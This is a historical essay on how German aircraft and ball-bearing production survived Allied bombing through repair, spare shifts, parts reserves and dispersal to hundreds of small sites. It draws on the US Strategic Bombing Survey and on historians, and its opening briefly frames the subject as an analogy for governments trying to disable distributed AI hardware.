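# Dispersal and repair of German war production under Allied bombing, and what they imply for AI hardware

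## The bombing campaign and the German war economy

From 1940 to 1945 the British and American air forces bombed Germany to try to destroy its war industry. They dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war, according to the *Summary Report* (1945) of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official American inquiry usually called the Bombing Survey. German aircraft and weapons output still peaked in 1944, when the raids were heavier than ever before. Repair crews got damaged plants running again within weeks, and managers split production among hundreds of small sites, some of them in woods and tunnels. Output collapsed only after the bombers had cut off fuel and transport. A government trying to stop a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) might face a similar difficulty, because the specialised chips that run such a system can be spread across many data centres,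 and the operators can repair them or move the work elsewhere. How far the comparison holds depends on the details of the German case, such as what the bombers could hit and how much slack German industry had.

### Who bombed what, and when

Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) began the campaign in 1940 with daylight raids on German industry, but gave them up when losses became unbearable. It then sent crews to bomb oil, aluminium and aircraft plants at night, and they too often failed to find them. So Bomber Command, the RAF's heavy bomber force, began bombing whole cities. It launched its first raid with a thousand aircraft against Cologne on 30 May 1942, and over three nights in late July and early August 1943 it destroyed about a third of the houses in Hamburg. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, told Allied interrogators that he had warned Hitler after Hamburg that more such raids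 might quickly end the war. No later city raid caused the same shock. The Bombing Survey traced production in ten bombed cities up to the autumn of 1944 and found that it fell moderately after each raid and recovered substantially within a few weeks. Most factories stood on the edges of the cities and had escaped the worst damage.

The United States Army Air Forces arrived in 1942 with a different doctrine, which was to bomb particular industries accurately by day. Their Eighth Air Force, based in England, flew its first heavy-bomber raid on 17 August 1942, against railway yards at Rouen in France, and first bombed Germany in January 1943. It achieved little for a year because it was small and spent months bombing submarine bases whose 12-foot concrete roofs its bombs could not penetrate. In June 1943 the two allies launched the Combined Bomber Offensive, which made the German aircraft industry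 the first priority, alongside ball-bearing production.

The offensive could regularly reach deep into Germany only after the P-51 Mustang, a fighter with enough range to escort bombers that far, came into service in December 1943. In the last week of February 1944 American bombers dropped 3,636 tons on aircraft plants. They spent much of the spring attacking French railways and bridges to prepare for the Normandy landings of 6 June. They first attacked Germany's synthetic fuel plants, large chemical works that made petrol from coal, on 12 May, and fuel became the priority once the armies were ashore. From the autumn a much greater weight of bombs fell on cities and railways.

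The Allies dropped most of their bombs late in the war. According to the Bombing Survey, the RAF dropped 16,000 tons in 1940, 46,000 in 1941 and 676,000 in 1944. Germany itself was hit with 481,400 tons in the second half of 1944, against 150,700 in the whole of 1943. Phillip Meilinger, a historian and retired air force pilot, calculates in *The USSBS' Eye on Europe* (Air & Space Forces Association, 2011) that 85.9 per cent of American bombs on Germany fell after the Normandy landings. Much of the growth in German production therefore happened under bombing that was light compared with that of the war's last year.

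The choice of targets changed as sharply as the tonnage of bombs dropped. Lancaster Archive's *Sorties, Tonnage of Bombs Dropped, Mine Laid and Aircraft Missing* gives yearly totals for Bomber Command, and its *Tons Of Bombs Dropped By Target Category* breaks them down by target. The table leaves out the smaller categories and the attacks on troops and ships.

| Year | All targets (tons) | Industrial towns | Oil | Transport | Airfields and aircraft factories |
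|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 13,033 | 137 | 1,719 | 2,148 | 2,149 |
| 1941 | 31,704 | 12,339 | 576 | 6,189 | 1,048 |
| 1942 | 45,561 | 35,637 | 12 | 135 | 1,543 |
| 1943 | 157,457 | 131,464 | 54 | 2,878 | 1,691 |
| 1944 | 525,518 | 184,688 | 48,043 | 98,361 | 19,909 |
| 1945 | 181,740 | 66,482 | 47,510 | 28,102 | 637 |

In 1943 Bomber Command aimed 83 per cent of its bombs at towns and 54 tons, a few aircraft loads, at oil. Bomber Command's totals are lower than the Bombing Survey's figures for the RAF. The Survey marked its British numbers as preliminary, and the RAF also had bombers outside Bomber Command. A British ton is also about 12 per cent heavier than an American one, which may explain part of the gap.

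### How accurate the bombing was

The tonnage dropped on a factory greatly overstates how much hit it. American planners defined the target area as a circle with a radius of 1,000 feet around the aiming point. The Bombing Survey found that only about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precision targets over the whole war fell inside this area, although the share reached 70 per cent in the best month, February 1945. Cloud, smoke and industrial haze hid the targets. Anti-aircraft fire kept the bombing runs short, and German fighters forced the bombers into tight formations that released their loads together, so the bombs fell in a broad pattern.

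The area within 1,000 feet of an aiming point is about 72 acres, whereas a typical German aircraft plant of the 1930s consisted of separate buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). Before the war the Air Ministry had limited most of those buildings to about 75,000 square feet each as a precaution against bombing. At the average rate, some 730 of the 3,636 tons of bombs dropped in the February 1944 raids would have landed within 1,000 feet of their aiming points, and much of that tonnage would have hit open ground between the buildings.

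The size of a target therefore mattered a great deal. The economist Walt Rostow, who helped choose targets during the war, recalls in *The Beginnings of Air Targeting* that only a few kinds of target, including synthetic fuel plants, were larger than the smallest bomb pattern a formation could lay. Crews could aim at the middle of a fuel plant and expect to hit something important, but they had no such margin for error with a workshop in a converted textile mill, even when the Allies knew where it was.

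### Who controlled German production

Germany had planned for short wars. In September 1941 Hitler was confident enough of victory over the Soviet Union to order large cuts in arms production, and the order for full production came only after the German defeat outside Moscow that winter. The Bombing Survey describes an economy with plenty of slack, in which much of industry worked a single shift, relatively few women had entered the factories, and shops and households held large stocks. Later historians have disputed how much slack there was, but few doubt that the aircraft industry had spare plant.

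Speer became armaments minister in February 1942 and kept the post until the end of the war. He reorganised the production of weapons and ammunition, and armaments output roughly tripled during his tenure. For most of the war, however, his ministry did not control aircraft production, Germany's largest arms programme, which had its own buyers, committees and production plans. The Luftwaffe, the German air force, bought its aircraft through the Air Ministry, where Field Marshal Erhard Milch was state secretary from 1933 until June 1944 and ran aircraft procurement from late 1941. Speer and Milch both sat on the Central Planning Board, which allocated raw materials and labour across the war economy from April 1942.

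That arrangement ended after the raids of February 1944. Responsibility for aircraft production passed to Speer's ministry through the Fighter Staff, an emergency body formed around 1 March 1944 to restore and disperse fighter production. The Bombing Survey names Karl-Otto Saur as the Fighter Staff's chief. Saur was an engineer from the Thyssen steel company who had risen through the construction and armaments organisation that Speer inherited. When the bombers began attacking fuel production a few months later, Edmund Geilenberg took on a similar role repairing the synthetic fuel plants, with top priority for men and materials.

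### How Allied economists judged a target

A small group of economists in London helped choose the Allies' targets. Colonel Richard Hughes, the chief planner of the American air forces in Europe, depended entirely on British intelligence in 1942 and wanted analysts of his own. The first, including Rostow, arrived that September and formed the Enemy Objectives Unit. In all, fifteen professionals served in it, thirteen of them from the Office of Strategic Services, America's wartime intelligence agency.

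Hughes first had the unit's analysts study single factories. Each report described what went on in every building of a German plant, how quickly the plant would probably recover from a raid, and which sections the bombers should destroy for the largest and longest loss of output. Analysts visited a British factory that used the same process and asked its manager which parts would be hardest to do without. The unit eventually produced 285 of these reports.

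By early 1943 the unit had worked out a theory for choosing which industry to attack. According to Rostow's *Waging Economic Warfare From London*, the aim was to find the fewest targets whose loss would have the greatest, quickest and most lasting effect on the battlefield. Analysts had to estimate how large a raid's effect would be, how soon it would reach the front, how long it would last and how far the Germans could reduce it.

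The unit called that softening "cushion", meaning the spare capacity, stocks and half-finished goods that keep supply going after a loss. People inside an industry tended to underrate it. According to *The CBO Plan*, a chapter of the official American air history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, analysts in Washington asked American railway experts how much capacity the country could do without. The experts replied that the railways were already strained and that any cut would be serious. On closer study, the analysts concluded that the country could lose almost a third without harming the war effort, because so much traffic was inessential. For German railways, they estimated that bombing would have to destroy more than 31 per cent of capacity before it had any effect at the front.

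"Depth" described how far back in the chain of production a target lay, and so how long its loss would take to reach the fighting forces. A steel mill is deep and a fighter assembly line is shallow. Part of the delay depends on how fast an army uses up its equipment. In April 1943 the unit estimated this by dividing the number of each weapon in front-line service by the number lost each month, which gives the time in which losses would consume the whole stock if no replacements came. Rostow reproduces the results:

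| Equipment | In front-line service | Monthly losses | Time to use up the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2,000 | 650 | 3 months |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 months |
| Submarines | 300 | 6 | 50 months |
| Army trucks | 400,000 | 8,000 | 50 months |

Ball bearings went into nearly every machine. If bombing had stopped all bearing production and deliveries of new fighters and tanks had ended immediately, losses of 650 fighters a month would have halved the force of 2,000 in about a month and a half. Half of the tanks would have been gone in five months. The unit forecast longer times, five months for fighters and nine for tanks, because factories would go on building from bearings already in stock or in the pipeline. The difference implies that these bearings would have delayed the effect by roughly three and a half to four months. By the same calculation, stopping submarine production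 would have taken far too long to reduce the fleet. The economists concluded that the Allies should sink submarines at sea and save the bombs for things that wore out quickly, above all aircraft.

Recovery time, the time a damaged plant needs to regain its earlier output, and depth could favour different targets. The analysts in Washington believed that the Germans could repair a fighter assembly plant in about a month but would need six months or more to repair an engine plant. Recovery time therefore favoured attacking engine plants. But a finished engine took between a month and six weeks to become part of a finished aircraft, and in that time more than 500 further fighters could leave the assembly lines, so the analysts put the assembly plants first. The London unit thought engines were the better target, but many of the engine plants were around Berlin, which the Americans did not expect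 to reach until late 1943 at the earliest. The bombers therefore attacked the assembly plants, even though the Germans could repair them faster.

Such a choice made sense only if the bombers came back, and the unit's theory required persistent attack on the chosen industry. A plant that climbs steadily from nothing to full output over four months loses the equivalent of two months' production if the bombers leave it alone. If they return every month and stop production each time, it averages one eighth of its capacity for as long as the attacks continue. The outcome therefore depends on how the re-attack interval, the time between strikes, compares with the recovery time.

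American bombers struck Schweinfurt, whose plants made about half of Germany's ball bearings, on 17 August and 14 October 1943. The first raid cut the plants' September output to 35 per cent of its earlier level, but the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in the second and did not return for four months. German officials used the pause to disperse the machinery, draw on stocks and substitute other types of bearing. The Bombing Survey found that bearing production had returned to its earlier level by the autumn of 1944 and that the raids had no measurable effect on essential war production.

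### The Bombing Survey as a source

Much of the evidence about these factories comes from the Bombing Survey. The American Secretary of War established it in November 1944, and its teams followed close behind the advancing armies to reach records before they disappeared. They inspected several hundred plants, cities and other areas, and found papers in bank vaults, barns, caves, a hen house and coffins. They questioned thousands of Germans, including nearly all the surviving political and military leaders, and wrote about two hundred detailed reports.

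The investigators could not enter Soviet-held territory. This limited what they could learn about dispersal, because firms had moved work east to escape the bombers. Focke-Wulf, one of the two main fighter builders, had shifted production from Bremen to Marienburg, Posen, Cottbus and Sorau, all in Soviet hands by the end of the war.

The air force, which sponsored the inquiry, also had a stake in its findings. According to the Air & Space Forces Association article, the idea came from Major General Muir Fairchild, who had taught the doctrine of precision bombing before the war, and the air force's commander, General Henry Arnold, wanted the findings as a basis for planning the postwar air force. Arnold took some care to make the inquiry independent. He chose as chairman Franklin D'Olier, the head of an insurance company with no background in aviation, and told him to report to the Secretary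 of War and the President. Civilians, including the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, ran the divisions. Their reports contain many findings that must have been unwelcome to the air force, such as the verdict on ball bearings. Meilinger still thinks the inquiry favoured strategic bombing at the expense of other air operations, and suspects that specialists drawn from management may have misjudged workers' productivity and morale.

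The testimony of German witnesses is a bigger problem. The Bombing Survey's aircraft team complained that every senior figure engaged in "buck passing" and tried to show that the failure of the air force was someone else's fault. The team rejected one favourite excuse, that constant changes of model and programme had held back output, because American factories had coped with just as many. Speer had more at stake than most. The Nuremberg tribunal later sentenced him to twenty years in prison for using forced labour, and it suited him better to talk about technical brilliance under the bombing than about who had done the work. He also maintained that ball bearings had been a true bottleneck and that heavier attacks on them would have had a major effect, but the factory records show only that the actual attacks did not have one.

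Rostow's account also warrants some caution because he was defending the oil campaign, which his unit had championed against British and American rivals, although he warns readers against exaggerating its part. On the whole, the output figures and dates in seized company files are better evidence than anyone's later explanation of them. But even the files may be misleading in places. The Bombing Survey could not establish what had happened to most of the fighters that the Luftwaffe recorded as accepted in the summer of 1944, and it acknowledged that some might have existed only on paper.

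## How bombed aircraft factories recovered in early 1944

American bombers attacked Germany's fighter factories from July to October 1943 and again from January 1944. Output fell after the earlier raids but doubled between February and July 1944, although the bombing was much heavier by then. Most of the bombs fell on airframe plants, which built everything in the aircraft except its engine and equipment.

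### What happened to output

In 1943 the bombers dropped 5,092 tons on 14 aircraft plants. On 17 August, the day of the first Schweinfurt raid, they struck the Messerschmitt works at Regensburg in Bavaria and flew on to North Africa. On 9 October they wrecked Focke-Wulf's assembly plant at Marienburg in East Prussia, in their longest raid up to then.

An aircraft counted as produced when the Luftwaffe accepted it after a test flight. Acceptances of the Me 109, Messerschmitt's standard single-engine fighter, fell from 725 in July 1943 to 536 in September and 357 in December. Acceptances of Focke-Wulf's FW 190 fell from 325 in July to 203 in December. The Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* attributes the fall partly to the disruption of moving work out of bombed plants and partly to bad weather, which prevented test flights and probably pushed some finished aircraft into later months' figures.

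The January figure supports that explanation. Recorded output of single-engine fighters that month was 1,315, against 560 for the two models in December. The average for the two months is about 940, only a tenth below July's 1,050. The raids had set back an industry that was supposed to be growing fast, but the December low exaggerates the damage. Fighter output was therefore recovering before the great raids of February 1944 and before the Fighter Staff was set up.

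Between 20 and 25 February American bombers hit 23 airframe plants and three engine plants, and over the next few weeks they struck every aircraft plant they knew of. Saur later estimated that by 1 March bombs had damaged three quarters of the factories that made airframes and did the main assembly. Even so, the Luftwaffe accepted more aircraft in March than in January. Monthly output rose by 109 per cent between February and July, to 4,007 aircraft. Small fighters made up a growing share of output, but the total weight of airframes still rose by 98 per cent.

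### What the bombs left intact

Most of the high-explosive bombs weighed 500 pounds, enough to blow off part of a factory's roof, dig a crater in the floor and damage equipment within a few yards. A steel-framed building usually stayed up unless the bomb hit a column or girder, and workers could replace the missing roof in a few days. To limit the damage, they left the windows open during alerts, which reduced the blast, and put up walls to shield the machines. The bombs would have done most harm to the structure by exploding just below the roof, but the Americans had few suitable fuzes until the second half of 1944, and many bombs went off in the ground.

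The machines survived better than the buildings. Saur estimated that bombing damaged up to 75 per cent of the buildings and up to 30 per cent of the machines and tools at the plants it hit. Crews often dug heavy machine tools, which cut and shape metal, out of tons of rubble and soon had them running again. William Werner, head of the industry's aircraft engine committee, reported in September 1944 that bombing had destroyed only about 5 per cent of the machine tools in the engine plants.

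Fire was more dangerous because it burned out electric motors and controls, and a big enough fire could ruin even the heaviest machine. The Bombing Survey's aircraft team concluded that incendiary bombs did more damage to aircraft plants than the same weight of high explosive, but incendiaries made up only 29 per cent of the tonnage the Eighth Air Force dropped on the industry.

Airframe factories depended less on machine tools than on jigs, the frames that hold parts in exact position during assembly. German workers bolted their jigs together from heavy steel sections and did not fix them permanently to the floor, so they could replace a damaged section or move the whole jig to another building. Many jigs were also outside the main target areas, because firms used them chiefly to make wings, tails and fuselage sections, while the bombers aimed mainly at the final assembly halls. Those halls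 contained few fixed machines, so final assembly could restart in almost any large space.

Kurt Tank, the head of Focke-Wulf, said in February 1944 that the raids had forced his company to spend about three million man-hours on new jigs and other tooling. That is roughly a year's work for a thousand people working 60 hours a week.

Engine plants would have been harder to restore than airframe plants. Their test stands, on which mechanics ran new engines, contained elaborate instruments and could take months to repair. One stray bomb hit a high-altitude test chamber and helped delay an improved engine for the Me 109. But in February 1944 the Eighth Air Force dropped more than ten times as many bombs on airframe plants as on engine plants.

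### Spare shifts

Until early 1943 the aircraft industry used less than half its capacity, because for years the Luftwaffe had asked for so few aircraft. Its chief of staff, General Hans Jeschonnek, once said he would not know what to do with more than 360 fighters a month. When production averaged about 700 aircraft of all kinds a month, the factories worked a single shift of 40 hours a week.

Suppose that a group of plants builds 1,000 aircraft a month on one shift, and bombs destroy half their capacity. The remaining half can build 500 a month on one shift and 1,000 on two, so output need not fall. If managers also lengthen each shift from 60 hours a week to 72, it can in principle build 1,200. This assumes that the second shift has enough workers and parts and is as productive as the first, which was seldom quite true. Even so, the Bombing Survey's aircraft team thought that, without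 the bombing, the plant Germany had in 1941 could probably have produced as many aircraft as the industry built in its best months of 1944.

Spare capacity varied across the industry. Some of the largest presses had run several shifts a day long before the airframe plants as a whole did. Engine makers had less spare capacity than airframe makers, and the BMW engine used in the FW 190 was often in critically short supply. Adding a second shift also required more workers, and by October 1944 foreigners and prisoners, many of them forced to work, made up almost half of the airframe workforce.

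### Interchangeable parts and full shelves

Several companies built each of the main fighters. Arado, Fieseler and AGO, for example, built the FW 190 alongside its designer, Focke-Wulf. The firms could help one another only if their parts matched, so each received production jigs copied from a master jig, along with its own master for keeping them accurate. The firms regularly sent these masters to be checked against a single control jig. A committee for each model, drawn from the industry and based at the designer's head office, arranged exchanges of parts between the firms.

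The system worked at Posen, in occupied Poland, where Focke-Wulf made all its tail assemblies for the FW 190. American bombers attacked Posen in February and April 1944 and knocked out the tail plant in May. The FW 190 committee sent identical tails from the reserves of Arado and Fieseler to Focke-Wulf's assembly lines, which gave Focke-Wulf time to restart tail production at several smaller sites.

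Substitution was impossible where a part had only one maker. Bosch in Stuttgart was practically the only source of magnetos, which supply the spark in an aircraft engine. The aircraft team thought a successful attack on Bosch before September 1943 might have delayed the whole aircraft programme by several months. That autumn the Air Ministry ordered that every item made above ground have at least two sources, but a few weak points remained. A raid on Darmstadt left the industry short of Plexiglas for cockpits in the first half of 1944.

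The raids of late 1943 also accidentally created a reserve of parts. They mainly hit the final assembly halls, while workshops elsewhere kept making parts that the halls could not yet use. For example, if the workshops delivered parts for 700 fighters a month and the damaged halls could finish only 400, there would be 900 spare sets after three months. The repaired halls could then finish 1,000 fighters a month for the next three months, with the workshops still delivering parts for 700. Some of the rise in output in the spring of 1944 was delayed production of this kind.

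### What the Fighter Staff did

Milch asked Speer for help because the Air Ministry was losing the competition for materials. Its allocations kept shrinking during the winter of 1943-44, despite two or three months of weekly meetings with Speer's officials, who were mainly concerned with supplying the army. Fighter production had ranked only seventh in the armaments programme until 1943, according to a witness at Milch's postwar trial (Harvard Law School transcript), but it moved to first with the Fighter Staff.

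Speer set up the staff by a decree of 1 March 1944. According to the prosecution's account in the records of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, it brought together industrial experts and officials responsible for labour, transport, power, raw materials and repairs. They met almost every day, first at the Air Ministry and later at Tempelhof airfield in Berlin, so the people who could release scarce steel or find a train were usually in the same room. Speer and Milch were joint chiefs, but Speer was ill until early May. The Bombing Survey's team believed Saur had displaced Milch within days, but the historian Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), thinks Milch remained effectively in control until the summer.

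The staff raised the working week from 50–60 hours to 72. From March to September all the plants operated seven days a week, and workers who had fallen behind schedule could not take Sundays or holidays off. Workers earned time and a quarter after 48 hours and time and a half on Sundays. Those working 72 hours received a pound and a half of meat a week instead of half a pound, plus cognac, cigarettes and chocolate. According to Tooze, these rewards went mostly to Germans and the most productive foreigners, while the rest faced harsh punishment. But workers who saw parts running low often stretched out the job to avoid losing the extra rations.

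Repair teams called flying brigades stood ready in Berlin and left for a plant as soon as it was bombed. Their task was to rally the managers and restart work in whatever conditions they found. Speer's ministry and the Todt Organisation, a state construction body, handled the major repairs. Couriers rushed scarce materials between factories, and officials took spare components from the Luftwaffe's depots. In June 1944 Speer told journalists that the recovery had been fast because he had also quietly brought in capacity from tank production.

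Saur and Milch toured the factories in a special train code-named Hubertus and punished managers on the spot. At Regensburg they court-martialled two building contractors for allegedly delaying repairs to the Messerschmitt works by demanding reasonable accommodation for their German workers. Saur put his own representatives into plants whose managers he suspected. The authorities arrested people for missing production schedules, and the staff threatened plant managers with the Dachau concentration camp. Fear sometimes produced results, as at the Ruhr steel mills, where managers who had dealt with Saur before were so frightened of him that they cleared a serious shortage of forgings, including the steel strips that strengthened aircraft wings.

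Other achievements rest mainly on Saur's own account. He claimed to have cut the number of aircraft models from 45 in February to nine in September, but the Bombing Survey's aircraft team could not reconcile this with the records. The staff also did not make the work more efficient. The industry produced about 1.5 pounds of airframe per worker per day in the summer of 1943, and 1.4 pounds in July 1944, despite much longer hours. The extra aircraft came from more labour and materials and from using up stocks of parts.

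On 1 August 1944 Speer extended the staff's authority to other weapons and renamed it the Armament Staff. Saur ran it until the end of the war. Top priority had worked for fighters because other industries had to wait, but near the end Saur was demanding more of every weapon at once. His aircraft programmes then called for far more material than anyone could supply.

### The orders placed in 1943

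The Bombing Survey's aircraft team accepted that the Fighter Staff had done a good job, but refused to believe that a change of management could suddenly multiply the output of something as complex as an aircraft. It reasoned that the materials and half-finished parts must already have been in the factories. Air Ministry officials had made the same point in the summer of 1944 when, as Tooze reports, they calculated that even the simplest fighter took six months to go from raw material to finished aircraft. The metal for a fighter delivered in March was therefore ordered and shaped from the previous September onwards, and the Fighter Staff's measures could not have had their full effect before August.

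The decisive orders dated from the second half of 1943. Milch had pressed for bigger programmes in 1941 and 1942 and had got almost nowhere. The official programmes of August and October 1943 at last required a steep rise, and the manufacturers ordered materials and scheduled work in their shops accordingly. The aircraft team's records allow a comparison of these plans with the number of single-engine fighters that the industry actually built:

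| Programme | January 1944 | July 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| April 1943 | 1,356 | 1,863 |
| August 1943 | 1,646 | 2,822 |
| October 1943 | 1,679 | 3,327 |
| December 1943 | 1,421 | 2,933 |
| Actual output | 1,315 | 2,627 |

Even at its most successful, the Fighter Staff fell about a fifth short of the October target. Output did grow at the rate planned in the October programme, but from March instead of January. The December figures were lower because Hitler personally ordered cuts to the fighter programme to make room for a four-engine bomber. His order hardly affected spring production, because materials for the larger programme were already moving through the factories.

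Saur also improved his early results by moving effort from making parts to finishing aircraft. The team thought this shift probably accounted for most of the success in March and April. The assembly halls would soon have run out of parts if it had continued, but the manufacturers used their new priority to bring in more material, and total output kept growing until July.

The aircraft team estimated that bombing, and the moves it forced on the industry, reduced output by about 18,500 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944. It subtracted actual output from the output planned in the official programmes, which it considered realistic on the whole. The estimate may well be too high, because the team itself described the programmes issued in the second half of 1944 as "fantasy".

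### Why the bombers did not return sooner

The bombers seldom returned to a plant before it had recovered. The Bombing Survey's aircraft team counted 130 targets in the industry. The bombers attacked 47 of these only once, 30 twice, and just 33 four or more times. The team added that the campaign was less persistent than these numbers suggest, since some repeat attacks came long after the first and others were needed only because the first had failed.

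American bombers hit Messerschmitt's Prüfening works at Regensburg on 17 August 1943, 25 February 1944 and 21 July 1944, at intervals of 192 and 147 days. Their raids on Marienburg were exactly six months apart. Over six months, a plant that takes three months to climb steadily from nothing to full output loses only a quarter of its production. The bombers attacked a few places much more often. They hit a Brunswick works connected with the twin-engine Me 110 five times between 15 March and 26 April 1944. German managers particularly feared a second raid in the first days after an attack, before they could get their machines out of the wreckage.

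Faulty intelligence helps to explain the long gaps. The Jockey Committee, a British and American body, recommended aircraft targets each week and decided when to suspend a plant from the list largely from damage reports based on aerial photographs. The photographs clearly showed holes in roofs, but not the condition of the machines underneath. Investigators who inspected the airframe plants after the fighting rated more than 60 per cent of the wartime estimates of equipment damage as poor. Allied intelligence believed that Germany was building 655 single-engine fighters a month in the first half of 1944, but the true average was 1,581.

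The air commanders also had less reason to bomb the factories again. German fighters that came up to meet the February raids had to fight the new long-range escorts. The Luftwaffe lost a third of its fighters and a fifth of its crews that month, according to Tooze, and more than half of its fighters in March. By the spring the Allies controlled the air over Germany, regardless of how many aircraft the factories delivered. The raids were meant to weaken the Luftwaffe before the Normandy landings rather than to shut the factories for good, and the Bombing Survey's team judged the assembly plants a wise choice for that purpose.

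Commanders then moved on to French railways and bridges, and after that to fuel plants. The Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* describes the attacks on the aircraft industry as suspended at this point, but the aircraft team's monthly figures show that the pause was short. American bombers dropped 5,234 tons on the industry in February, 10,224 in April and 2,842 in June, then 7,398 in July and 8,442 in August, although aircraft plants now ranked third at best and crews often bombed them only as secondary targets. Output had kept rising even through the heavy raids of April. By the summer, the factories being bombed again also mattered less, because their owners had moved much of the work to small sites that Allied intelligence had trouble finding.

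## Splitting aircraft production among hundreds of small sites

Some aircraft firms had begun moving out of the bombers' reach in 1940, but the German government did not order the whole industry to disperse until February 1944. The firms then had to move at the height of the raids, while the Fighter Staff was demanding more aircraft than the firms had ever built. Dispersal made it almost impossible to cripple the industry by bombing its factories. But it also took labour, managers and tools away from building aircraft, and it left every firm dependent on the railways.

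### From Focke-Wulf's move to the general order

Focke-Wulf was the first important aircraft firm to move. British raids on Bremen in 1940 and 1941 convinced Kurt Tank that its works there were too exposed, and he chose four towns farther east: Marienburg, Posen, Cottbus and Sorau. The firm had an order for 300 fighters a month and made each site responsible for 125, according to the Bombing Survey's plant report, which RyanCrierie transcribed in the online forum thread *US Strategic Bombing Survey*. The firm could therefore lose any one site and still meet the order.

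Distance protected these sites only until the bombers' range grew. When the Americans reached Marienburg on 9 October 1943, nobody had sounded a warning and everyone was at work. The raid killed 114 people and injured 76. Each of the four sites was also still a large plant, easy to photograph and hit. American bombers struck all four in April and May 1944, and Focke-Wulf delivered 719 of the 1,050 fighters planned for that quarter.

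The firm recovered quickly because it had also spread its work around each of these towns. It kept reserve tools in stand-by workshops near the main plants, and after a raid its crews set up salvaged machines and parts in scattered small shops. Monthly deliveries fell to 218 in May and climbed to 367 in August, the firm's best month of the year. In the autumn a reorganisation of the industry split the work further. It barred all manufacturing within about a mile of an airfield except final assembly, and some firms ended up with 40 or 50 shops.

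Most of the industry waited much longer. In 1942, Air Ministry officials completed a study of how to disperse all the aircraft plants, but the High Command disliked its defensive character and industrialists objected that dispersal would be inefficient and costly. The ministry shelved the study and told firms only to move their stores of material into neighbouring towns. A plan to disperse the ball-bearing makers was also shelved. Horace Gilbert, a professor of business economics who served on the Bombing Survey's aircraft team, recounts in *The Air Offensive Against Germany* (1946) how Luftwaffe commander Hermann Göring reacted to the Schweinfurt raid of October 1943. The next morning, Göring angrily demanded to know why nobody had dispersed the bearing industry. He calmed down when someone reminded him that he had promised the Luftwaffe would protect the country from such attacks.

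The general order to disperse followed the heavy raids of late February 1944. Saur told the Bombing Survey's aircraft team that he had planned to divide 27 main aircraft plants among 729 small ones, or 27 for each main plant. By the end of the war the industry had reached about 300, or 11 for each. Gilbert gives a figure of 329 locations, all occupied in March and April 1944, from a few miles to several hundred miles away. The engine makers moved the work of about 51 plants, some of them created by earlier dispersal, to 249 locations between April and August.

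These totals do not measure how much work had left the old factories. At the end of the war, some firms were still using the parts of their bombed buildings that had a usable roof.

### How firms split a plant

Each company had to find its own new premises, though it could use the 1942 study as a guide. Fighters had top priority, which made it fairly easy to requisition buildings and transport. Firms took over textile mills, tram depots and whatever else was available. Many of these buildings had brick walls and wooden posts, which made them easier to wreck or burn than the steel-framed halls the firms were leaving.

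The managers then divided production of the aircraft itself among separate sites. German fighters were small, and firms had built them in sections since before the war, so a workshop making wings or tails could move elsewhere with its jigs and send finished sections to the assembly hall. A plant at Frankenburg, 40 miles from Kassel, made wing panels for the FW 190. Bombers attacked the Fieseler aircraft works in Kassel on three days but never hit the wing plant. Saur's programme called for several sources for each part, each section and even final assembly, so that if bombs destroyed one, the others could add a shift.

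Before moving, a workshop usually worked extra shifts to build up a stock of finished parts. A shop that doubled its output for a month could stand idle for the next month without holding up the assembly line. A few firms had spare machines or jigs and could start work at the new site before closing the old one. Even so, output normally dipped for a while.

The Air Ministry or the industry's main committee ordered workers, both German and foreign, to move with their work to the new locations, which kept experienced teams together. The new shops usually remained branches of the parent company rather than becoming independent subcontractors.

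Suppliers split up in the same way. Bosch, which made nearly all the industry's magnetos, moved part of its production to Silesia and later Moravia, and scattered its Stuttgart operations among 70 nearby shops. Vereinigte Deutsche Metallwerke, which made propellers and landing gear, had grown from a single plant in 1934 to about 19 by 1945. During one of the company's moves, from Hamburg to Marburg, the industry ran critically short of the mechanisms that adjust propeller blades, and the shortage lasted several months.

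Focke-Wulf still got all its jigs from a single plant at Gassen, which American bombers attacked only once, on 11 April 1944. Investigators thought, in a report transcribed by RyanCrierie, that a determined second attack might have crippled the firm, since every new workshop needed jigs before it could start. Scattering final assembly had therefore made Gassen a better target, but the Allies did not recognise this.

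### Messerschmitt at Regensburg

Early in the war, Willy Messerschmitt believed that bombers from Britain could not reach his main plants at Augsburg and Regensburg. His firm nevertheless began to disperse at the start of 1943, months before it was first bombed, as the historian Bertrand Perz (2022) shows in *KZ-Zwangsarbeit für eine rationelle Rüstungsproduktion im Luftkrieg*, which draws partly on company files. One motive was a shortage of workers. In January 1943 Messerschmitt signed a contract with a company owned by the SS to move part of the production at Regensburg to the SS concentration camp at Flossenbürg, where prisoners would do the work.

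The American raid of 17 August 1943 stopped production at Regensburg for some time. In September the development department at Augsburg moved into an army barracks in the Alpine village of Oberammergau. During the autumn and winter the Regensburg company moved part of its Me 109 production to Gusen, another concentration camp, near Linz in Austria. By May 1944 Flossenbürg and Gusen produced about 35 per cent of the company's output. The firm had therefore shifted a large share of its work before the Fighter Staff's programme could have had much effect.

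By October 1944 the Regensburg company employed 13,370 people in its own plants, and its subcontractors employed 6,777 more. Aircraft sections now had to travel much farther. At some firms, workshops several hundred miles apart made different sections and sent them to two or more equally scattered assembly points. The Bombing Survey's aircraft team cites Erla, a Leipzig company that also built the Me 109, as an example from the last months of the war.

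Gilbert could not tell in 1946 whether the Germans meant dispersal to be permanent or a stopgap while they prepared underground factories. The documents Perz cites suggest that by November 1943, three months before the general order, Milch at least saw surface dispersal as a stopgap and wanted Messerschmitt to move somewhere better protected. Small workshops needed many more workers and much more transport than a single efficient plant, and the firm was soon looking for tunnels large enough to bring production together again.

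### What dispersal cost

Dr Frydag, the head of the industry's main aircraft committee, told the Bombing Survey that dispersal had required about 20 per cent more workers. The extra people moved materials, inspected parts, chased late deliveries and kept production schedules. Frydag estimated that such indirect workers had risen from a little over 40 per cent of the workforce to over 50 per cent. The two estimates agree. If 60 of every 100 workers had built aircraft before dispersal, and the same 60 made up only half of the workforce afterwards, the total would have risen to 120. Records for October 1944 show an even larger share of indirect workers, 57 per cent, in the plants the aircraft firms ran themselves.

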